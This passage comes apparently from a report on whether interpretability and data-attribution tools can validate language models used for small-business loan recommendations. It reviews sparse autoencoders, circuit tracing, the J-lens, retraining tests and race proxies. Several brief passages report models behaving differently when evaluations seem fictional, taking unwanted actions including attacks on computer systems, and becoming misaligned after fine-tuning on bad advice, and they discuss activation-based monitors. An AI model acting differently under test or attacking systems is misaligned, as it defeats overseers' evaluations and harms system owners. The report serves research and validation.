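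Real autoencoders differ in a similar way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed and found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared just 30% of their features. Autoencoders with the penalty above were more stable than those with a newer design. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as one useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model uses. So if an independent reviewer trains a second autoencoder and can't find the developer's "seasonal trade" feature, that alone doesn't prove the developer wrong.

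The number of features also matters. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a related kind of feature and wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and features tended to become more specific as their number grew. A validator who turned off one feature for seasonal trade might therefore leave narrower features for ice-cream stands and ski shops active.

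Features also have no built-in labels, so researchers or a second language model read the texts that activate a feature most and propose one. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for addition features by running every possible sum of two numbers below 100, and found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labeled a feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can run every possible loan application, so it would be harder to notice that a feature labeled "weak borrower" actually responded to the gloomy tone of some memos.

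Der, Kamath and Thompson (*Circuits Updates*, June 2026) presented autoencoders that work on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. But observing that a feature is active supports only the same sort of claim as a probe does. To show that the feature affects the model's behavior, a researcher has to change it.

### Switching features on and off

In an intervention, the researcher edits an activation partway through the computation and lets the model continue. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a feature's direction v. Steering adds more of it:

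new activation = activation + α × v

If ablating the seasonal-trade feature makes the refusal less likely, the feature had a causal effect on that output. If nothing changes, the conclusion is weaker, because another pathway may have the same effect. A large edit strength α can produce activations that would never occur on a real application, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it normally behaves.

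Patching reduces this problem by using activations from a second, real run. A validator might write two applications that differ only in whether the bakery closes for the winter, run the model on both, and copy one activation from the second run into the first. The usual measure of the effect is

share of the gap closed = (patched − first run) / (second run − first run)

Suppose the logit for refusal exceeds the logit for approval by 2.0 when the bakery closes for the winter and by 0.5 when it stays open. If patching one layer lowers the difference from 2.0 to 0.8, it removes 1.2 of the 1.5-point gap between the two applications, or 80%. This shows a causal effect for one pair of applications. To claim that the model generally penalizes seasonal firms, the validator would need many pairs, with different trades and finances.

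### Tracing a path from prompt to output

Circuit tracing links features into a graph of the steps between prompt and output. Ameisen and colleagues first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, built from features. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at any one token.

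They then run the substitute on a single prompt. To match the original model exactly, they add an error term wherever the two differ, and they keep the attention patterns (which tokens the model draws information from) fixed as the original model produced them. With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum, and each earlier feature contributes

activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

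These contributions are the links in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so software removes those with little influence on the output, and the researchers group features with similar meanings by hand. They then test the result by intervening on the original model.

Lindsey and colleagues used this method on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also included a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment supports the claim that the intermediate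 step exists and affects the answer, but this step is only part of the mechanism, along with the shortcut and whatever else the graph leaves out.

The graph can leave out much of the model's computation. The substitute for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the one for a smaller, 18-layer model had an error of 11.5%. On prompts that the smaller model got right with less than 80% confidence, its substitute, running without corrections, chose the same next token half the time. In one graph from the smaller model, 61% of the influence from prompt to output ran entirely through features, and the rest passed through error terms that nobody can interpret. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, the researchers couldn't trace why, because nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error.

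Making a graph readable removes still more detail. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared the number of nodes they kept with a score for how much of each node's important input the graph still explained.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A validator could fit the 27-node graph on one page of a report, but the graph would omit over 40% of what the score measures.

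The links that remain predict fairly well how features affect each other in the real model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. The predicted and actual effects of an edit also matched well one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and reported the layer where the edit had the largest effect, which makes it easier to confirm a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues did at least label and group the features before measuring the effects. A validator should also choose the layer in advance.

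For a loan memo, the fixed attention patterns may be the most serious gap. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph contained a feature that marks the correct option but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. In the bakery case, a graph might link the refusal to the credit policy's line about seasonal trades without explaining why the model gave that line more weight than the healthy accounts on the next page.

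The graph also shows only active features. If the model refused because nothing in the application activated a feature for good collateral, the graph would not show that unless the validator thought to add the feature. Each graph explains only one token, and a memo has hundreds. If the model writes its reasons before its recommendation, the graph for the word "refuse" may trace mostly back to the memo's own earlier sentences.

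Several circuits can account for the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues used the same model and the same prompt, an analogy about capital cities, to compare their substitute with an older design that has separate features for each layer. The average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps in one graph and 3.7 in the other. They also found that Haiku adds numbers by combining many rules of thumb, while Kantamneni and Tegmark had described addition in language models as rotations on a set of clock faces. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts partly overlap. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that multiple circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and that a single circuit could have multiple interpretations. Finding one circuit that fits therefore doesn't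 allow a validator to rule out the others.

### Translating activations into words

The newest methods turn an activation directly into text. An early version, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the table the model normally uses after its last layer. This works well in late layers but poorly in early ones, where the model represents information differently.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one list changes when each number in another list changes slightly. The researchers calculated how a small change to the activation at a given layer would alter the final activation at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get one table, J, for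 each layer. The readout is

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × activation))

where W is the model's usual final table, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate concepts that the model could put into words from the ones it is about to write anyway.

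In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about a painting. As the model copied, the readout included "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word was in the text. The researchers also asked the model to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high in the readout. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

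Only about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active at any moment. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the combinations that such small sets can form, and found that it accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, they split each concept's representation into the portions inside and outside the J-space, made the edits the same size, and repeated the swap.

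| What the researchers swapped | New concept reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6% to 7% of the concept's variance. When the researchers also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the last figure fell to zero. This is good evidence that what the model reports depends on the J-space. With its J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

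The 90% outside the J-space is a problem for a validator. In another test, the model correctly continued a passage written in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the readout only when the question was explicitly about time. The model used the information without representing it in the form that the lens detects. If the readout for the bakery contains "seasonal" but not the bakery's postcode, the postcode could still have affected the recommendation.

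The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers describe extensions for phrases, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy values at some positions corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. In results they describe as preliminary, it recovered intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the original lens. They also released their code and some ready-made lenses, so a bank running an open-weight model wouldn't have to start from scratch.

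During some safety evaluations, the readouts contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. A loan model might similarly treat a validator's invented applicants differently from real ones if their files look artificial.

Anthropic has also trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary sentences, a method it calls activation oracles. These answers are easier to read than a ranked list of words, but they can be plausible and wrong. A validator would still need an intervention to check whether a concept mentioned in an answer had any effect.

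### From full explanations to monitoring

The leading interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering models to working on specific safety problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully, and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is going better than explaining models completely, which has proved difficult.

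Lindsey's other reasons concern the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read the reasoning may miss more. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic has needed to find out why its models took unwanted actions, including attacks on real computer systems, and these investigations often depend on knowing what a model was representing when it acted.

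Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This limit is notable because Anthropic has full access to its models and employs many of the people who invented the tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes many monitoring techniques as new, and says their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

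American Banker's opinion piece *Anthropic cracks Claude's black box open. Banks may benefit* acknowledges that the J-lens is not yet a production-grade governance tool, but predicts that once banks can inspect how a model reached an answer, regulators and auditors may ask whether they did. That seems likely. For now, though, a bank could reasonably reply that J-lens readouts can give it reason to investigate a model but prove very little when they look good.

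### Trials on financial text

Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), employees of the US lender Discover Financial Services, made an early attempt to apply these methods to finance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, they studied GPT-2 Small, a model then five years old. They gave it eight invented customer complaints, such as a refused payment plan for someone on unemployment benefits, and asked whether each was an example of a fair-lending violation. The model favoured "Yes" over "No" every time, by a factor of about 2.3 on average. But "Yes" was the expected answer to all eight, so a model that favoured "Yes" regardless of the complaint would have done just as well.

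They designed their second test better. In each of four prompts, a woman with a credit score of 800 qualified for half as large a loan as a man with the same income and a score of 600. In the matching prompts, both borrowers were men, so the answer to whether this was a gender-based violation should change from "Yes" to "No". The model's answer did change, but only narrowly, with "Yes" receiving between 50% and 54% of the combined probability of the two answers in the first set and between 45% and 48% in the second.

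Golgoon and colleagues then used patching to find which of the model's 144 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) were responsible. These heads explain a shift of about five percentage points in a model that was almost evenly split between answers. One of them, head 10.7, pushed the model strongly towards the correct answer in this test, but it was among the three heads that pushed hardest against the correct answer in an analysis of the first prompts. The results don't contradict each other, because the methods and prompts differed, but they show that a validator can't assign a head a fixed role after one test.

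Tatsat and Shater patched the same model on eight statements of basic finance, such as what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise. They too found that head 10.7 helped and head 9.6 hurt. Both heads already belonged to a well-known circuit from 2022 that GPT-2 Small uses to choose between two people's names, so they probably do something more general than financial reasoning. A validator could reuse the paired prompts and free software from these studies on a model that clearly performs the task, but could not reuse the list of heads.

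Most of Tatsat and Shater's other experiments used sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, mainly one with 2 billion parameters. To detect bias in loan decisions, they wrote a few biased sentences and noted which features were consistently active. They then measured what share of a new text's active features were on that list, and flagged the text if the share exceeded a threshold. They reported five results.

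| Loan text, in brief | Bias score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single mother with irregular income, so high risk | 0.41 | Flagged |
| Men of this age repay more responsibly than women | 0.40 | Flagged |
| Refused because female entrepreneurs often default | 0.36 | Flagged |
| Stable job and good credit score | 0.28 | Passed |
| Assessed on income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.25 | Passed |

The order is sensible, but five sentences can't establish an error rate, and even for the most neutral sentence, a quarter of the active features counted as bias-related. The method also measures the language of a text rather than the fairness of a decision. It would miss a model that refused more women while writing politely about cash flow, and might flag a memo that warned against discrimination. A bank could perhaps use it to select officers' memos for review before fine-tuning, if it had a few thousand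 labelled memos to set the threshold and measure the errors.

The experiment on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) is harder to reuse. When features related to finance made up less than 20% of total activity, the system retrieved official documents before answering. Tatsat and Shater show the effect of retrieval on one question about the deadline for a company filing. The answer with retrieval was more detailed and cited a source, but the answer without it already contained the usual deadline of four business days. Low activity in finance features may mean that the model has drifted off the subject. But a confident, invented answer about a filing deadline would still be about finance, so those features could be highly active.

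In Tatsat and Shater's most substantial test, Gemma-2B sorted sentences about companies' financial health into five categories, from very negative to very positive, and the researchers compared its answers with human labels. They then steered a feature related to credit risk and ran the test again. The number of very positive sentences the model classified correctly rose from 654 to 953, and the number of neutral sentences it misclassified as somewhat positive fell from 132 to 36. Steering therefore improved the model's answers on those sentences, but this doesn't show that the model now gives more weight to credit risk, because the researchers report no comparison with steering an unrelated feature or adding a line about credit risk to the prompt.

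A validator could run both comparisons in a day or two. This before-and-after design is the most reusable part of the study. If the bank left the steering on, it would be running a different model from the one it had tested, and would have to validate the steered model too.

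## Whether the tools can show conceptual soundness

Attribution and mechanistic tools can supply some of the evidence that a language model is conceptually sound, mainly about the bank's own fine-tuning data, but they can't establish soundness by themselves. A list of influential files doesn't show what rule the model learned from them, and a rule that looks sensible on the applications a validator tests may fail on others.

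For the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies, a review of conceptual soundness covers a model's whole design, including its data and the developer's tests. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), Wells Fargo employees writing in their own names, start from the 2011 guidance in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* and work out what such a review could involve for a generative model. Their review covers the choice of base model, data quality, specification (such as prompts and fine-tuning settings), explainability, fairness, and benchmarking against other models. Much of this evidence concerns decisions that people made and can write down. An attribution score cannot show why a bank fine-tuned a model when a good prompt might have been enough, or why it included memos written under an older credit policy.

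### The argument for relying on the tools

The case for using the tools as evidence of soundness has three steps:

1. To show that a model is sound, a bank needs evidence that its behaviour rests on suitable data and suitable reasoning.
2. Attribution identifies the data behind a behaviour, and mechanistic tools identify part of the reasoning.
3. If both look suitable on the cases tested, the design is sound for its intended use.

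The demand for evidence about data and reasoning is right, as long as "reasoning" doesn't mean a full theory. The scorecard gives older firms more points, but the bank doesn't have to prove why older firms default less. The validator can accept the pattern because it holds in later years' loans and experienced lenders find it plausible. The agencies likewise allow interpretability measures or comparison with other models where theory is impractical. A bank therefore needs reasonable grounds to believe that the model relies on relationships the bank would be willing to base loans on. Good results alone aren't enough, because a relationship can hold in past data for reasons that later disappear.

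### Two models with the same influential files

As Sindlinger and colleagues found, attribution is an imperfect guide to the data. But even perfect attribution would leave a gap.

Suppose that in thirty of its memos the bank refused a firm that closes for the winter, and that all thirty firms also had less than three months' running costs in cash. Model A learns from these memos to refuse seasonal firms, while Model B learns from them to refuse firms that are short of cash. The bakery closes for the winter and has two months' running costs in cash, so both models refuse it.

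| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery: seasonal, two months' cash | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ski shop: seasonal, twelve months' cash | Refuse | Approve |
| Plumber: open all year, one month's cash | Approve | Refuse |
| Pharmacy: open all year, twelve months' cash | Approve | Approve |

The same thirty memos could top the attribution list for both models, and retraining without them could make both approve the bakery. The validator would read thirty reasonable refusals of firms with little cash and conclude that the data were suitable, even though Model A would still reject ski shops with plenty of cash.

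Something similar happens in real networks. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on the same statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The median model correctly answered 89% of new questions of this kind. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and models that failed these questions had fitted the original task as well as those that did better.

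Yang and Park show that a validator who knows the entire training set and sees high accuracy on familiar cases still can't tell how a model will treat a new combination. They did not run attribution, so they can't say whether the same examples were influential in every model.

When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal representations, accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 27% and 28%, whereas training them to imitate its outputs left accuracy at about 7%. So the important difference was in the representations, but a simple probe applied before fine-tuning detected it unreliably. Only seven of the fifteen models that later generalised best had probe scores in the best tenth.

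For the loan models, the validator's easier option is to submit the ski shop's application and see what happens. Attribution is useful here because it suggests that test. Someone who has read the thirty memos knows that they share two traits and can write applications that have only one of them.

### A postcode that stands in for race

Suppose the model recommends refusing most applicants from one postcode, and firms there do default more often, so its recommendations look correct. But most business owners in the area are Black, and the model has learned to infer race from the postcode and rate applicants lower if it infers they are Black.

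Attribution would lead the validator to real files about real defaults, and an intervention on the model's activations could show that the postcode affects the recommendation. The validator would get the same two results whether the model treated the postcode as a proxy for race or as a sign of flood risk or weak local trade. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, so the bank could accept the second model but not the first, apart from any reasons it owes a refused applicant.

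Removing race from the application doesn't prevent this. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) points to names and addresses as possible cues, and found that in simulated loan files an applicant's college activated the same layers of a model as explicit statements of race. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) compared a language model with a standard method that estimates race from surname and neighbourhood. Among Black voters in North Carolina, the standard method made more mistakes in richer areas, but the language model did not. Lenders use methods like the standard one to test for discrimination when they have no record of applicants' race, so a model might infer an applicant's race correctly in cases that the bank's own test gets wrong.

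Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers, looked directly for representations of race inside Google's Gemma-3-12B. Their paper, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, is a preliminary draft that does not represent the Bank's views. They gave the model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with names associated with Black Americans and 27.3% of the others, so an audit of its decisions would have found no bias.

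Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups grew through almost all layers. The researchers multiplied this difference by up to 40 and added it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with White-associated names. In some middle layers, the largest edits turned nearly all approvals into refusals. Edits based on the difference between two sets of names from the same racial group had much less effect. Shifting the activations for refused applicants with Black-associated names in the opposite direction produced few approvals.

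Such large edits show how the information could affect decisions, but the equal approval rates suggest that it normally has very little effect. Sparse autoencoders at four layers produced no feature with a racial meaning, which is more worrying for a validator. A validator who cleared the model after searching the feature list for race and finding nothing would have missed information that could reverse the model's decisions.

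To tell whether a postcode's effect reflects race or flood risk, the validator could compare postcodes with similar flood records and trade but different racial makeup. The validator could also test whether the effect passes through the part of the model that responds to explicit mentions of race. The comparison needs no access to the model's internals and would be easier to defend.

### From tested applications to untested ones

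Suppose a validator draws 300 applications at random, checks the influential files and internal pathways behind each recommendation, and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of recommendations rested on a bad rule, the chance of seeing none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The validator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. At 5,000 applications a year, that could still mean as many as 50 bad recommendations. The estimate applies to future applications only if they resemble past ones.

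Getting 300 internal explanations would also be difficult. Tripathy and Buckmann needed only one average difference for all their applications, but circuit tracing has to be done separately for each prompt and has given satisfying insight for about a quarter of them. At that rate, the validator would have to trace about 1,200 prompts. The 300 successes would probably be the simpler cases, so they would no longer be a random sample.

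A defender of the tools could answer that a mechanism covers more than the cases used to find it. For example, anyone who has seen the scorecard's table can work out the score of any applicant. If researchers could find a mechanism that general in a language model, it would be much safer to draw conclusions about untested applications.

The evidence so far is mixed. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) located directions that represent race in two models making university admissions decisions. Averaging out the differences along these directions reduced bias by 37% to 57% in a Gemma model and by 32% in a LLaMA model. The directions found for admissions also worked for hiring, but the correction could fail when the admissions prompt used a different template or stated the applicant's race.

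Tripathy and Buckmann also had a second language model search for instructions that would make Gemma treat the two groups differently without mentioning race. The most effective set directed Gemma towards applicants whose overall presentation resembled that of successful past borrowers. On new applications, Gemma approved 37.6% of applicants with White-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. In the other three searches, the gap ranged from about 2 to 22 percentage points. An instruction to favour firms like the bank's best customers would be similar, and somebody could add it to the credit policy after validation.

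The bank should therefore validate the model together with its prompt and template, and repeat the tests when either changes. The validator should also use any proposed mechanism to predict the model's output. For example, a validator who thinks the model relies on cash reserves can predict its recommendations on a hundred new applications before running it on them, including some applications that separate the effect of cash reserves from that of seasonality.

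### What boosted-tree models offer

Supporters of the tools might reply that this asks too much. The agencies call for rigour in proportion to a model's importance, and accept that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. They also let a bank that urgently needs a model use it before validation is complete, with suitable controls. Lenders already use boosted-tree credit models, which are harder to read than a scorecard because they add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of earlier ones.

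Tatsat and Shater list SHAP among the usual explanation methods for credit scoring. SHAP divides a prediction among the model's inputs by averaging the effect of changing each input over every possible order. Suppose a model has only two trees, which add to an applicant's log-odds of default:

- The first tree adds 0.6 if the firm has any late payments and subtracts 0.2 if it has none.
- The second tree adds 0.4 if the firm has a late payment and its cash earnings are below 1.5 times its loan payments. Otherwise it adds nothing.

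The bakery has one late payment and a ratio of 1.2, so its total is 1.0. A reference firm with no late payments and a ratio of 2.0 has a total of −0.2. We can explain the difference of 1.2 by changing the reference firm's values to the bakery's, one at a time. If the late payments change first, they add 0.8, and the ratio then adds 0.4. If the ratio changes first, it adds nothing, and the late payments then add 1.2. Averaged over the two orders, late payments contribute 1.0 and the ratio contributes 0.2, which add up to the difference.

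This explanation doesn't show that late payments cause defaults, and when two inputs usually move together, the way it divides the contribution between them can be rather arbitrary. But the validator has much more evidence than SHAP provides. The model has a fixed list of inputs, so the validator knows that it can't use a postcode unless the bank supplied one, although other inputs can still act as proxies. The developer can build the trees so that an extra late payment never improves a score. The validator can compute contributions for every applicant on file, drop a suspect input and refit the model in minutes, and compare the model's probabilities with thousands of repayment records.

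The loan-memo system can respond to anything in an application, including its spelling. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that SHAP takes a lot of computation on text and may score only individual words. They think finding the source of each fact in an output is feasible, but explaining the model's behaviour in general is much harder. They suggest systematic behavioural tests as a possible substitute for a general explanation.

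So the reply is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete explanation of a language model, since banks don't have one for boosted trees either. But the two cases still differ, because SHAP supplements a good deal of other evidence for the boosted-tree model, while an equally partial explanation of the language model would have to make up for the lack of such evidence. Decisions about small-business credit are also material, so the standard is higher under proportionality.

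Benchmarking might show that the bank doesn't need the language model for the hardest part of the job, estimating the probability of default. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want validators to try simpler methods before accepting a generative model's extra complexity. Tripathy and Buckmann cite research in which language models typically performed worse than established credit models on structured data. The bank could use a boosted-tree model for the estimate and the language model only to summarise documents. The bank would then have less to prove about the language model, although a slanted summary could still sway the loan officer.

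### Removing suspect files and retraining

Attribution is most useful for a narrower claim, that a particular group of the bank's own files caused a suspect pattern. The bank can check this by retraining, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the accuracy of the ranking. For the remark about the bakery's seasonal revenue, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The validator writes 200 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the firm closes for part of the year. The outcome to measure is the seasonal gap, meaning how much more often the model refuses the seasonal version.
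2. The validator ranks the 40,000 loan files by their influence on the choice between refusal and approval for the bakery and similar firms, and reads the top few hundred.
3. Suppose many of these files are refusals that cite seasonal revenue. The validator flags all 300 such refusals in the data, including those with low ranks, because similar files can stand in for one another.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original base model on all the files, then without the flagged refusals, and then without 300 other refusals chosen at random. The random files must also be refusals, because removing any 300 refusals might make the model more lenient.
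5. The developer repeats all three versions with five random seeds, keeping the number of training steps the same.

The table gives invented results for the seasonal gap, in percentage points.

| Seed | All files | Without flagged refusals | Without random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 | 21 |
| 2 | 19 | 11 | 20 |
| 3 | 22 | 7 | 23 |
| 4 | 26 | 13 | 22 |
| 5 | 21 | 10 | 19 |
| Average | 22.4 | 10.0 | 21.0 |

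The gap is on average 11 points smaller without the flagged refusals than without the random ones. Comparing the two versions seed by seed gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 15 points. The validator could report that the flagged files cause roughly half the seasonal gap under this training recipe. Retraining can't show whether lenders ought to be wary of seasonal firms.

Repeating the runs is essential because results vary with the seed. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned a language model 40 times on German credit data, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 71% to 72%, depending on the number of training examples, but for 17% to 23% of cases, at least two models gave conflicting predictions. *f-INE* (2025) presents a formal hypothesis test for influence under this kind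 of randomness and applies it to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters.

The procedure had a modest effect in a real trial. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects 45% of the time. They used 12 seeds for each version of the data. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing a random fifth barely changed it. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

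The influence scores were fairly stable between seeds, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Some correlations between base models were negative, so a bank that switches base models should rank its files again. Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain why the influential examples mattered. These examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting data by these traits worked less well than selecting it by influence score.

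The flagged files may have caused the problem even if removing them changes nothing. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary conversations. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 28.5% to 26.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance with three seeds. Replacing the same answers with correct ones lowered the rate to 19.5%. The bank could add a version of the test in which credit staff rewrite the reasoning in the flagged memos. If this narrowed the gap, the bank would have a remedy, but not proof that the original memos caused the problem.

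Another option is masking, where the model still receives the chosen words as input during fine-tuning but isn't trained to produce them. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) used attribution to choose which words to mask in a set of bad medical advice, and cut misaligned behaviour 23-fold in one model and 36-fold in another. Masking the same number of random words had no effect. The bank could mask the sentences about seasonal revenue and keep the rest of each file.

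The check is feasible for a bank's own data. At ten hours per run, the fifteen runs in the example would take 150 hours. Many banks would probably use low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) argues that this also makes influence functions more practical. Epifano needed about 12 hours on a high-end processor to score 13,698 examples, plus 20 retraining runs to test the ranking. But a language model that rated each example's harmfulness cost a few dollars and picked better examples to correct. Before paying for attribution, the bank should find out whether a search for "seasonal" flags the same files.

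None of this applies to pretraining data. The bank usually doesn't have the text, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of data on that scale. Even the developer would have to repeat pretraining for each version and each seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing set of five to study the effect of the seed, but their largest model had 410 million parameters. In Yang and Park's experiment, the pretraining seed usually affected generalisation much more than the fine-tuning seed did, so a developer might need more repetitions to detect an effect of the same size.

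The bank can still measure the seasonal gap in the base model before fine-tuning, and fine-tune two or three other base models on the same files. If the original base model already refuses seasonal firms more often, some of the 10 points that remained without the flagged refusals probably came from its earlier training. The bank could then choose a base model with a smaller gap, though it would never learn which web pages caused the difference.

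## Outcomes analysis and monitoring of language models

Validators cannot use attribution or mechanistic tools for outcomes analysis, because these tools are limited to the model and its training data, while a default happens later, in the borrower's business. Even a validator who knew every file that influenced an approval would have to wait to see whether the firm repaid. The tools can help after someone finds a failure, although simpler methods have sometimes worked better.

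The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies add that outcomes analysis helps evaluate expert judgment when a model's design relies heavily on it. This applies strongly to the loan-memo model, which learned from 40,000 files of officers' judgments.

### How long defaults take to appear

Defaults and confirmed frauds are recorded events, so a validator can count them. Suppose the bank expects 4% of the loans its system recommends to default within a year. Of the first 400 to mature, it expects 16 to default, but 24 do, which is 6%. If the true rate is still 4% and borrowers default independently, the probability of at least 24 defaults is

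P(X ≥ 24) = sum over k from 24 to 400 of C(400, k) × 0.04^k × 0.96^(400−k) ≈ 3.4%

The figure for 23 defaults would be 5.4%, so 24 is the smallest count that the bank can distinguish from chance at the 5% level. Even if the true rate has risen to 6%, the bank will see 24 or more defaults only about 53% of the time. It would need about 680 matured loans to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

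If the bank approves half of its 5,000 applications a year, it makes 400 loans in about two months, then waits another twelve months for the last of them to mature. The wait is much longer for a small group. If seasonal firms receive 5% of the loans, the bank would need over three years to make 400 loans to them and another year for the last of those to mature.

Borrowers don't default independently, which makes an increase in defaults even harder to detect. If the underlying rate varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a 6% default rate is no longer distinguishable from an ordinary bad year. The bank could control for the economy by randomly assigning applications to the new system or the old scorecard, but it would need roughly 640 matured loans in each group for a difference between 4% and 6% to be significant.

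Vendors replace their models faster than loans mature. OpenAI, for example, had launched GPT-5.1 by November 2025 and had moved on to GPT-5.5 by the end of April 2026 (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). A bank that adopted each new version would change models several times before its first 400 loans matured, and the results would apply to a model it no longer used. Early missed payments give a quicker but less reliable warning. Fraud detection is easier to check, because the bank usually learns within weeks whether an alert was right.

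### Testing on loans that have already matured

One shortcut is to test the new model on old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) did this with loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. With the simplest prompt, GPT's predictions had an AUC of 50.5%. AUC is the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so this was hardly better than chance. The test required no access to the model's internals.

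A good result would be harder to trust, because the model may have read about what happened next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured this by giving Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date. They asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. Their measure of recall is

lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

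The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 for Kodak on 29 July 2020, when news of a government loan sent the shares soaring. Average recall was well above zero for years before the model's training cutoff in December 2023 and fell to almost zero immediately afterwards.

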